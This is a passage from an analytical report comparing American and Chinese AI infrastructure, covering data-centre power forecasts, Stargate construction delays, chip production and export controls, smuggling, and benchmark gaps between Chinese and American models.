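Steady growth from 21 to 84 GW works out to about 41 percent a year and a total of 236 GW over the five years. Other forecasters expect far less. The International Energy Agency expects 120 GW of new data centres worldwide by the end of the decade, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. TechInsights' *Made in China, Fueled by the Gulf* (2026) forecasts a little over 100 GW worldwide in five years. SemiAnalysis's American total is about twice either world total, which is too large a gap to put down to counting IT capacity in one forecast and total site power in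 another, since that could explain a gap of 20 to 40 percent.

The 2026 forecast deserves more confidence than the 2030 one because it is based mainly on buildings that analysts can already see, while most of the 2030 figure depends on sites where construction hasn't started.

A single company can greatly affect such forecasts. SpaceX wants to add 10 GW in 2027, almost half of what SemiAnalysis expected from the whole country in 2026. TechRadar's *SpaceX's AI expansion faces a major electricity challenge* reports that SemiAnalysis considers this achievable and has identified sites for about 9 GW. But at Colossus 2, environmental limits will eventually restrict 2.5 GW of turbines to an output of about 1.24 GW. Even with another 1.2 GW from the grid, the site would be about 300 MW short.

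### What satellite images show

Epoch AI found that the record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. This is good evidence that the leading developers keep building, but weak evidence about typical projects, because one site can set a record while dozens of others stall. The International Energy Agency's broader satellite count covers 93 large AI sites around the world, whose capacity grew from less than 2 GW to 17 GW in two years. It includes only sites where construction has begun, so it cannot show how many projects never start.

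The record for IT capacity at a single site may grow more slowly from now on. The largest site on Epoch AI's list of plans, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should have 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028. That is 2.2 times today's record about 18 months later, a doubling time of 16 months. At the old pace, the record would be about 3,600 MW by then. But some sites go from empty land to operation in less than two years, so one that starts in early 2027 could bring the record back towards the trend by the end of 2028.

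Ed Zitron, an industry critic who writes the newsletter Where's Your Ed At, complained in 2026 that companies call a campus operational when only part of it has opened. Amazon described its New Carlisle campus as "fully operational" in October 2025, when seven of 30 planned buildings were running. Zitron also claimed that nobody had built a 1 GW data centre. Epoch AI estimated New Carlisle's capacity in November at 1,037 MW, but the margin of error is wide enough that he could still be right. He could find only a few hundred megawatts of the roughly 1 GW that Microsoft said it was adding each quarter, but he relied on public announcements and would have missed many leased buildings.

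### Stargate against its schedule

In September 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced five new Stargate sites and seven gigawatts of planned capacity over three years, according to Axios' *OpenAI announces five new sites for Stargate data center project* (2025). OpenAI said the site in Lordstown, Ohio, was on track to operate in 2026. It also said Lordstown and the site in Milam County, Texas, could together reach 1.5 gigawatts within 18 months, or by March 2027.

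The table gives total site power and the completion dates that Epoch AI expected in April 2026.

| Site | Planned power | Expected completion | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | Late 2026 | All eight buildings probably open |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | Late 2028 | First building due in late 2026 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico (Project Jupiter) | 2.2 GW | Late 2028 | Buildings nearly complete, power plant not begun |
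| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | Late 2028 | First building due in October 2026 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | Late 2028 | Grid connection still needs state approval |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Late 2028 | Foundation work in early 2026 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 GW | Unknown | Some land cleared by early 2026 |

Abilene is only slightly late. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) first estimated that 0.6 GW was operating there in April and that the campus would be complete in the third quarter. Six days later, Epoch AI halved the figure and moved completion to the fourth quarter, after a post by Oracle implied that only 200 MW of IT capacity was running. Oracle told investors on September 10 that it had received six of the eight buildings (Kern, 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*). Epoch AI's November estimate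 of 824 MW of IT capacity assumes that the last two opened around November 1, which Oracle had not confirmed.

OpenAI also dropped a plan to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW, but Microsoft took over the adjacent 900 MW site. A list of cancellations might include the expansion even though the country may lose no capacity.

Port Washington was supposed to open in the second half of 2027. The state regulator accepted the application to connect it to the grid as complete, then reversed that decision, so the review has to start again. ServerNews' *Крупный ИИ ЦОД Oracle в Висконсине не хотят подключать к электросети* reports that the research firm Aterio now expects partial power in December 2027 and full power in October 2028. If the regulator is slow, full power could slip to April 2029. Aterio's main estimate is later than the developers' schedule but matches Epoch AI's estimate.

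Project Jupiter is in more trouble. In June Oracle told investors it would deliver capacity there in the first half of 2027. In September it sent the developer a force majeure notice, which can excuse a company from its obligations because of events outside its control. Asianet Newsable's *AI Data Center Delays Raise New Questions For ORCL, BE And APLD* explains that the notice protects Oracle if the campus misses a planned 2028 launch. Oracle said the notice did not by itself mean there was a delay.

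Lordstown will almost certainly miss its 2026 date. Satellite images in early 2026 showed no large data centre under construction, and the city has banned future ones. Milam County and Lordstown are unlikely to reach a combined 1.5 GW by March 2027, since Epoch AI expected Milam County to reach 1.2 GW only in late 2028. Abilene took about two and a half years to build, and the other six sites have to add seven times as much power as Abilene in the next two years.

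### Electrical equipment from China

Bloomberg's story was mainly about equipment. Data centres need transformers to change the voltage of their power supply, switchgear to control and protect circuits, and batteries to cover interruptions. These parts make up less than 10 percent of construction costs, but a site cannot open without them. China is the world's largest producer of this equipment, and American factories cannot meet demand.

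Yearly American imports of these three kinds of equipment rose from $33.2 billion in 2020 to $77.1 billion in 2025, according to the Coalition for Prosperous America's *America’s AI Boom Has a Trade Policy Blind Spot*. China supplied 59 percent of the imported batteries in 2025. Its direct share of transformer imports fell from 27 to 10 percent, but the coalition, which campaigns for tariffs, thinks some of this diversification exists only on paper and cites Chinese exports to Vietnam. American factories make transformers too, so China's share of the total supply is smaller than its share of imports.

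Chinese suppliers also help American developers avoid delays. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that American brokers now sell Chinese equipment, that some hyperscalers buy it directly, and that xAI probably uses transformers or circuit breakers from the Chinese company Sieyuan. Few buyers publicly admit to buying Chinese equipment.

A tariff would do less harm than losing the supply. If the parts made up as much as 10 percent of Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, a 50 percent tariff on all of them would add $1.9 billion per gigawatt. At the Carnegie Endowment paper's rate, a delay of about four months would cost the same. An export ban could delay sites for longer, because replacement factories take years to build. Hitachi Energy announced a transformer plant in South Boston, Virginia, in September 2025 and expects it to start operating in 2028.

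Batteries give China more leverage than transformers do. Buyers willing to wait can get transformers from South Korea, Mexico or Canada, but China makes 99 percent of the cathode material for lithium iron phosphate batteries. If China cut off supply, off-grid sites would be hit hardest, because they need batteries to steady their own power plants.

### Building abroad

American companies can avoid some limits at home by building abroad, and the largest plans are in the Gulf. Epoch AI lists Stargate UAE, a 1 GW project within a 5 GW campus that the Emirati company G42 plans to build. At full size, the campus would have about half as much power as the seven American Stargate sites combined. In Saudi Arabia, the developer DataVolt plans a 1.5 GW campus at Neom, but its first 300 MW is not due until 2028, so building in the Gulf is not necessarily quicker.

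The war in Iran has made these plans riskier. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably would not derail the growth of compute, but could slow data-centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI. The war could therefore hurt projects in the United States that depend on Gulf money, as well as projects in the Gulf. This early forecast does not show that any Gulf project stopped.

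Developers also face local opposition abroad. Google had to halt work on two data centres in Finland after an outcry led to an environmental review, according to The Week's *Data centers*. Most new compute still goes to the United States, and Trump has threatened to penalise companies that build elsewhere, which gives them another reason to stay.

### How far delays slow growth

The news has worsened since SemiAnalysis published its objection. *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓* (정, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that at least 47 large American projects had been delayed, withdrawn or refused approval by October. *IREN and Microsoft Revise Texas Data Center Schedule; Delays Possible* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in November Microsoft was dropping some projects it considered risky while it reviewed sites linked to Nebius and two other providers. Goldman Sachs thinks only half of planned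 capacity may open in the near term.

Much of the planned capacity that never opens was unlikely to from the start. Requests to connect to the Texas grid have reached 474 GW, more than five times the grid's record demand, and the state's chief utility regulator, quoted by Kern, says much of it "will not actually come here". CleanTechnica's *Good News* (2026) cites a Wood Mackenzie count of 241 GW of disclosed data-centre capacity, a third of which was under active development. First-time developers account for almost half of the American pipeline.

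Delays at serious projects reduce compute, but a constant delay has little effect on the growth rate. Suppose capacity additions would have grown by 41 percent a year, as in SemiAnalysis's forecast, and every project opens six months late. Additions in any year are then about 16 percent lower than planned, or 29 percent lower if every project is a year late, but they still grow by 41 percent a year. Growth slows only if delays keep getting longer or developers start fewer projects.

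Abilene finished about three months later than Epoch AI first expected, the first Nebius building was six or seven months late, and Project Jupiter may be a year or more behind Oracle's June schedule. If these delays are typical, they are reducing US capacity in a given year by perhaps a tenth to a third of what serious developers planned. Three projects are a small sample, and analysts chose to write about two of them because they were late, so the true reduction could well be smaller.

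Texas's permit freeze ended in mid-November after about two months, but Governor-elect Hinojosa has promised another pause after she takes office on January 19. Large sites usually take more than a year to build, so a long pause in 2027 would mostly reduce the capacity that opens in 2028 and 2029.

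## China's electricity, chips and data centres

China builds power plants much faster than the United States. It generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2025, a third of the world's total and 2.4 times as much as the United States (Tian and Wen, 2026, *China's electricity advantage in the AI race*). That year it added more than three times France's generating capacity, and it plans to add another 1,500 GW by 2030.

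Two-thirds of China's new capacity should come from renewable sources, much of which will produce little power on evenings with little wind. But the remaining 500 GW averages 100 GW a year over five years, compared with the 15 to 20 GW of accredited capacity that SemiAnalysis expects the United States to add.

China's data centres used about 170 billion kWh in 2025, only 1.6 percent of the country's electricity, according to *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. Official projections put their use at 800 billion kWh in 2030, but Inc. Russia reports a BloombergNEF forecast of only 329 billion.

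The official projection implies an average load of 91 GW, compared with 38 GW in BloombergNEF's forecast. Mint's *China's AI power play* cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that China will have about 400 GW of spare capacity in 2030. If that forecast is right, China could easily supply either load.

### Ulanqab

Some of the cheapest power is in Ulanqab, a farming city in Inner Mongolia about 350 km from Beijing. Companies are building or planning 89 data centres there and have committed to about 15 GW of capacity, according to أولكوت and وو in *الصين تسابق الزمن لبناء المزيد من مراكز البيانات*, an Arabic version of a Financial Times report.

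Data centres in Ulanqab pay about 0.358 yuan (5.3 American cents) per kWh, compared with 0.80 yuan in Beijing. A site that draws 1 GW all year would save about $580 million at the Ulanqab price. The city's average temperature is 4.3°C, which reduces the cost of cooling. Goldman Sachs estimates that construction costs about 20 percent less there than in China's largest cities, though it did not compare Ulanqab with American sites.

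Many of China's data centres should take 12 to 18 months to build, compared with 18 to 24 months for a typical American one. At the rate given in the Carnegie Endowment paper, finishing six months sooner would be worth nearly $3 billion per gigawatt in the United States. A Chinese company benefits from finishing sooner only if it has chips to install.

Workers are easier to find too. Global Times' *Inside China's 'unlikely' AI computing hub* reports that 22 projects in one development zone employ nearly 30,000 construction workers. CNN found no public opposition to data centres in China, according to Antena 3's *China vrea să construiască cel mai mare centru de date din lume*. The Communist Party restricts protest, so this does not show that residents approve. A restaurant owner in Ulanqab told CNN that he had twice as many customers as before but the environment was less clean.

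Most of the 15 GW does not exist yet. Ulanqab's computing industry used 4.3 billion kWh in 2025, an average of about 0.5 GW. Water is also scarce, and one industry official warned that this could become a problem as the city adds data centres.

### From the power plant to the data centre

In China, as in America, a national surplus of electricity doesn't guarantee power at a particular site. BloombergNEF found that in some Chinese regions, connecting a data centre to the grid can take longer than building it. Around Shanghai, high prices and limits on energy use restrict new data centres. In the north and west, wind and solar farms sometimes produce more electricity than those regions can use.

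Ulanqab's advantage comes from putting data centres near the power supply. The energy analyst David Fishman thinks Inner Mongolia may have the largest local surplus of electricity in the world. The authorities let some projects there connect a power plant directly to a data centre, much as American developers do. Li credits China's unified grid and its 43 ultra-high-voltage lines, which carry power from the west to the eastern cities, but Ulanqab is on a separate grid that serves only western Inner Mongolia.

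This suits training better than services that need an instant reply. However, according to The Standard's *Surging AI computing demand reshapes China's data center landscape*, a signal takes about four milliseconds to travel to Beijing and back, which is short enough to serve many users there too.

Beijing also requires new projects in the national computing hubs, which include Inner Mongolia, to cover more than 80 percent of their yearly electricity use with renewable power or green certificates. Large projects now need central government approval before construction starts.

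### Gigawatts and shares of compute

China has about 24 GW of operating data-centre capacity and the United States has 56 GW, according to SemiAnalysis data in the Financial Times report. Another 50 GW in China is under construction or announced. China's operating capacity is 43 percent of the US figure, but it has added only about 14 percent as much compute as the United States since 2022, by Epoch AI's count. The United States accounts for 72 percent of the compute added worldwide in that period and China for about 10 percent.

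The gigawatt figures must include a lot of ordinary computing, such as websites and storage. Epoch AI estimates that the equivalent of 16 million H100s was operating worldwide at the end of 2025. At Colossus 2's ratio of power to compute, these chips would need only about 13 GW. Even if older chips doubled that, the total would be less than half the American figure alone.

Chinese chips also do less computing per watt. If all of China's capacity were as inefficient as Horinger, the Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, the 43 percent figure would fall to 17 percent, close to Epoch AI's result. The match is partly coincidence, because many Chinese data centres use Nvidia chips and many do no AI work, but it shows that less efficient chips could explain much of the difference.

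ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gave the most detailed public estimate of China's computing power in April 2026. It adds up the chips from each source, measured in H100-equivalents.

| Source | Median estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
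| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The total is about a seventh of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide. Without the rented chips, it is about 1.8 million, or 9 percent, which agrees with Epoch AI's count by location. ChinaTalk took its Huawei figures from Epoch AI, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the two counts were independent. A second ChinaTalk estimate, based on what Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, also came to about 2.8 million.

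### Idle data centres

China used only 36.8 percent of its AI computing capacity in 2025, according to a state research academy cited in Xataka's *Donde antes había vacas y patatas, hoy hay centros de datos*. Much of the demand was in the eastern cities, far from the cheap new data centre sites. The figure is national, so it does not show how much of the idle capacity belonged to state-backed centres.

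Demand has grown quickly since then. Edison Lee, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, told the Financial Times that there was no risk of overbuilding because use of AI models was rising so fast. Rents for AI chips are rising too, according to Világgazdaság's *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben*.

Higher rents show that companies want more good chips, but they are weak evidence that the idle centres have filled up. A centre with old processors, or too few chips to train a large model, can stay underused while the best chips are scarce. Beijing seems to take underuse seriously, since operators in the national hubs must now keep utilisation above a set level.

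### How export controls limit Huawei

An AI chip consists mainly of logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them, which supply the data. Huawei designs the Ascend chips, and the Shanghai company SMIC makes most of their logic dies. American export controls restrict the machines SMIC can buy and the memory Huawei can import.

The first limit is lithography, the use of light to print circuits on silicon. SMIC cannot buy the most advanced machines, so it prints the finest patterns with older ones in several passes, which is slower and allows more errors. Its best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre. The process that the Taiwanese company TSMC uses for Nvidia's newest chips fits 224 million, according to Epoch AI's comparison of Huawei and Nvidia. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold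 advantage until at least 2030.

Huawei could compensate with larger dies, but a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. In a simple model, if *D* is the number of defects per square centimetre and *A* is the area of the die:

*Share of good dies = e<sup>−D × A</sup>.*

Huawei's 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, has dies of roughly 665 square millimetres, while its successor, the Ascend 950, has dies of roughly 400 square millimetres. Epoch AI thinks Huawei made the change to improve its yield, the share of dies that work. Assuming 0.2 defects per square centimetre for illustration, 26 percent of the larger dies would work, compared with 45 percent of the smaller ones. The same wafer would produce 70 percent more usable silicon with the smaller dies.

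SMIC is also slow. An Ascend processor takes about eight months to produce, compared with about three for similar chips at TSMC, according to a JP Morgan estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

Even so, SMIC could make far more logic dies than Huawei can use. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* put SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If all of it went to Ascend chips, SMIC could make tens of millions of dies a year. But Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and China's largest memory maker, CXMT, is only beginning to produce it in quantity.

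Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips in 2026, with memory from several sources.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | A slower type than HBM, probably from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

About a third of these chips depend on foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. The 950PR avoids the shortage because Huawei designed it for processing a user's request, which needs less memory bandwidth than generating the answer.

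### Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's

Huawei's 1.5 million chips have the computing power of about 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia's 5.9 million have that of 23 million H100s. Huawei will therefore produce less than 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia. Epoch AI's upper estimate is 6 percent.

Other estimates are similar or lower. The Council on Foreign Relations put Huawei's output at 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, even assuming that Huawei would make two million chips in the first year and four million in the second. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress that Huawei will produce 1 to 2 percent as much advanced AI compute as the United States in 2026.

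These comparisons leave out Huawei's Chinese competitors, which account for just over a fifth of the Chinese-made compute in ChinaTalk's estimate. Including them would not change the results much, particularly since the two comparisons with Nvidia also leave out Google's and Amazon's chips.

Even with more memory, Huawei would remain far behind Nvidia in the compute it can produce. Epoch AI expects that by 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as China can produce for Huawei, down from 73 times in 2026. But Nvidia will also get nine times as much compute from each gigabyte. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would therefore produce about 1 percent as much compute as Nvidia. If it also smuggled in another ten times that amount of memory, it would reach 11 percent.

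In the longer term, Huawei plans to stack layers of logic, which would fit more transistors into the same area without better lithography. The first Ascend chip made this way is due in 2030. Nvidia expects to ship stacked chips in 2028, on a much denser process.

### More chips and more electricity

Huawei makes up for weak chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks, while Nvidia's comparable system connects 72 chips in one rack. By ChinaTalk's figures, a 910C has about 0.77 times the peak compute of an Nvidia H100, and Nvidia's B200 has about 2.5 times that of an H100. CloudMatrix therefore has about 1.6 times the peak compute of a rack of 72 B200s, but uses more than five times as many chips.

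Cheap electricity makes it affordable for China to run less efficient data centres. At Horinger's efficiency, a data centre would need 2.5 GW to match the computing power that Colossus 2 gets from 1 GW. The extra 1.5 GW would cost about $700 million a year at Ulanqab's electricity price, which is small compared with the cost of the chips.

The bigger problem is the shortage of chips. Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, judging by Epoch AI's comparison with Horinger. Huawei's entire 2026 output would not match that one American site. At Horinger's efficiency, that year's Huawei chips would use about 1.8 GW, an eighth of the capacity companies have committed to in Ulanqab alone. Newer Ascend chips probably use less power for the same work, so they would probably fill even less of that capacity.

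Linking more chips also brings diminishing returns, because chips in a training run must constantly exchange results and spend more time waiting as their number grows. Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, so Huawei's chips probably achieve a smaller share of their rated speed.

The weakness matters less when a model is generating answers, because that work depends mainly on how fast memory delivers data. If an Ascend 950DT costs $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, it offers as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's $40,000 B300. Li reports that the Sugon 8000 in Zhengzhou, a cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made chips, could meet 5 to 10 percent of China's demand for AI output if used only for that. China can therefore serve many users with its own chips, as long as it can make enough memory for them.

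### The H200 and two governments' limits

Foreign chips could fill China's empty data centres much faster than Huawei's could. The United States first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. Nvidia then designed weaker versions for China, and Washington restricted those too. In December 2025 Trump reversed course and said approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which has about the same peak compute as the H100 but more memory.

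The rule that followed in January 2026 replaced a presumption of denial with a review of each application. Financial Express's *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists its conditions: shipments to China may not exceed half of those to American customers, laboratories in the United States must test the chips, and chips that enter the United States on their way to China face a 25 percent tariff.

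Washington then approved the sale of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December and May, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*. If most were H200s, they would provide about as much compute as all the chips Huawei makes in 2026. By mid-May, however, Nvidia had delivered no H200s under the new rule. Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026) reports that buyers had pulled back after guidance from Beijing.

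China's government wants its companies to buy Chinese chips. Data centres that use them get better tax treatment and discounts on electricity and water. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Beijing let in the first Nvidia H200s in August, for ByteDance and Tencent, but required most of each company's allowance to stay outside the mainland. Several large internet companies have since received about 10,000 H200s each.

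Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. On November 17 it said it had stopped shipping them but did not explain why. About 600,000 H200s were reportedly in Hong Kong, waiting for permission to enter the mainland. That count is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales, because $2.4 billion for 600,000 chips would be $4,000 each, a tenth of the price Epoch AI gives for a B300. Either Nvidia recorded most of the sales at another time or the count is too high.

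If the count is right, Beijing is keeping out compute equal to about two-thirds of what Huawei will make this year. It is accepting a worse chip shortage now so that Chinese chipmakers have customers. This makes the effect of American export controls harder to judge, since some of China's shortage comes from its own government's policy.

American enforcement has been uneven. Reuters reported that a Chinese university with close ties to the army bought H200s in October despite being on an American blacklist. According to a congressional committee's summary of testimony by Nvidia's lawyer, Alibaba and ByteDance suggested changes to the conditions for H200 sales, and Nvidia passed the suggestions on to the government. The summary does not show whether officials accepted any of them.

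### Smuggling

ChinaTalk estimates that smugglers have brought about as much compute into China as legal importers have, though nobody knows the amount with any precision. ChinaTalk raised its estimate for 2025 by 30 percent, from 240,000 H100-equivalents to 312,000, after prosecutors in one case revealed a plot by executives at the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China.

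The Justice Department has charged 17 people in six smuggling investigations since Trump returned to office. Its best-known target is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. American officials began investigating the company in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. The Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed only on November 23, 2026, after Jensen Huang briefly resigned from Nvidia over his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

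The department also blacklisted a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. The Insider's *США ввели санкции против компании предполагаемой китайской шпионки* reports that the subsidiary had paid about $4.2 billion in advance to Megaspeed and other companies to rent compute in South-East Asia. Alibaba says it never diverted restricted chips and will contest the listing.

### Compute rented abroad

Chinese companies have had less need to smuggle chips because they could rent them abroad. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips, partly to serve Chinese customers. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent the equivalent of a million H100s, which is the largest category in its estimates and the least certain. The largest known part of that total is a cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia.

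During training, chips mostly exchange data with others at the same site. This weakens ChinaTalk's argument that the delay in sending data over long distances might prevent Chinese companies from using this compute for large training runs. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, Senator Maria Cantwell has cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance trained models in overseas data centres.

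A new American rule took effect on November 19, 2026. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide more than a set amount of compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), and linked data centres count as one. Most companies also need a licence to send such chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the supplier meets reporting requirements.

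Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until about February 17, 2027, to get a licence. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or videos. This exemption could matter a great deal to ByteDance, which owns TikTok.

The rule may not survive a court challenge. The Commerce Department used to advise that export controls did not cover renting out computing power, and it had asked Congress for a law letting it regulate the practice, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The department now says the practice has been illegal since 2023, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

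Enforcement will depend partly on other governments. Malaysia plans to advise its data centres to stop serving the blacklisted companies and will make operators disclose their imports of AI chips. A Chinese customer could still hide behind an intermediary or split its work among many small providers, although 750 chips is a low limit for anyone trying to train a frontier model.

ChinaTalk's April estimate implies that Chinese companies would lose more than a third of their compute if they could no longer rent any abroad. Huawei would need about 14 months to replace that compute at its 2026 rate of production.

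## How close Chinese models are, and what catching up would change

Chinese companies have access to about a seventh of the world's AI compute, yet by most measurements their best models are only four to eight months behind the best American ones. The value of that lead depends on what a country can do with a better model in those months.

### Measuring a lag in months

Epoch AI combines scores on many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since 2023, an American model has always had the highest score. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

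Chinese companies make most of the best open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that others can run and change them. In a separate calculation, Epoch AI found that open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best models of any kind, open or closed, between January 1 and May 28, 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better. To account for uncertainty in the scores, it recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up with an older model if it beat that model in at least 5 percent of these recalculations.

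That test is generous, and the average lag grows to six months if the open model's central estimate has to be higher. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI, scored 151.6 on its release on April 20, above the 150.0 of OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, but below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 18. Compared with these two models alone, K2.6 was five months behind at release, and the lag grew by a day each day until a better open model appeared.

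The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. An analyst could therefore correctly describe the same gap as either four months or eight.

### What government testers found

The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) treats models like students and benchmark tasks like exam questions. It estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty with this formula:

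*Chance of solving a task = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−(ability − difficulty)</sup>).*

CAISI (2026) scored GPT-5.5 at 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800. On the scale CAISI uses in its charts, every 400 points of lead multiplies the odds of success by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solved half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, whereas DeepSeek's published results, which came from different tests, implied a lag of about two months. The table gives the percentage scores from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers another leading Chinese open-weight model.

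| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics competition (OTIS-AIME) | 100 | 97 | 99 |
| Graduate science questions (GPQA) | 96 | 90 | 91 |
| Public software problems (SWE-bench Verified) | 81 | 74 | 75 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 78 | 44 | 42 |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive) | 71 | 32 | 39 |

CAISI has never published PortBench, so developers cannot have trained their models on it. The Chinese models do much worse on it than on the public software problems. But they also do badly on the hacking puzzles, which are public, so familiarity with the questions cannot fully explain their results. The mathematics and science tests have become too easy to separate the best models from those slightly below them.

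Overall, GLM-5.2 performed like GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier. GLM-5.2's cyber skills matched those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

The UK AI Security Institute reached a similar result on cyber skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which used 70 short tasks ranging from beginner to expert level. GLM-5.2 again matched Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed by five months. The institute also tested the models on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and had not been among the leading cyber models.

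The lag was longer on the long task, although UK AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks to test on than short tasks. In 2025 it had measured lags of six to ten months. It warned that the narrower gap does not predict how quickly open models will match the large jump in cyber skills that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. By October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open model for cyber work, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind. The tests differed, so this only suggests that the gap has widened.

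### Kimi K3 and the latest scores

The claim that China had caught up spread after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol when the evaluator Arena tested them on building web pages and other visible parts of software. K3 also ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 for text and cost 40 percent less. According to Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that K3 had overturned the belief that Chinese models lagged American ones by six to eight months.

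Arena ranks models by which answers people prefer, so it is a poor guide to performance on tasks whose results people cannot judge at a glance. A week after K3's release, CAISI (2026) and its British counterpart published a joint test of K3's cyber skills. They gave it 41 real flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running its own code on the target, while the best American models did so on 20 flaws on average. On "The Last Ones", K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2.

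Percentage gaps between benchmark scores can also mislead. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) gives a gap of 2.7 percent from Stanford University's AI Index, published in April. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence figures of about 9 percent in May and 3 percent in October. Stanford and Bloomberg Intelligence measured different things, so their figures don't show that China fell back sharply within weeks and then recovered.

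The October figure compares DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which scored 81.1 on the LiveBench test, with Anthropic's best model, which scored 83.4. The same result looks worse for DeepSeek when measured by points lost, because its model lost about 14 percent more than Anthropic's. Only three of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese.

The most recent assessment is less favourable to China. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) reports late-November index scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and says Chinese models may lag by up to nine months. He attributes the lag to export controls, immature Chinese chips and American efforts to stop copying.

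### Reliability, unreleased models and scale

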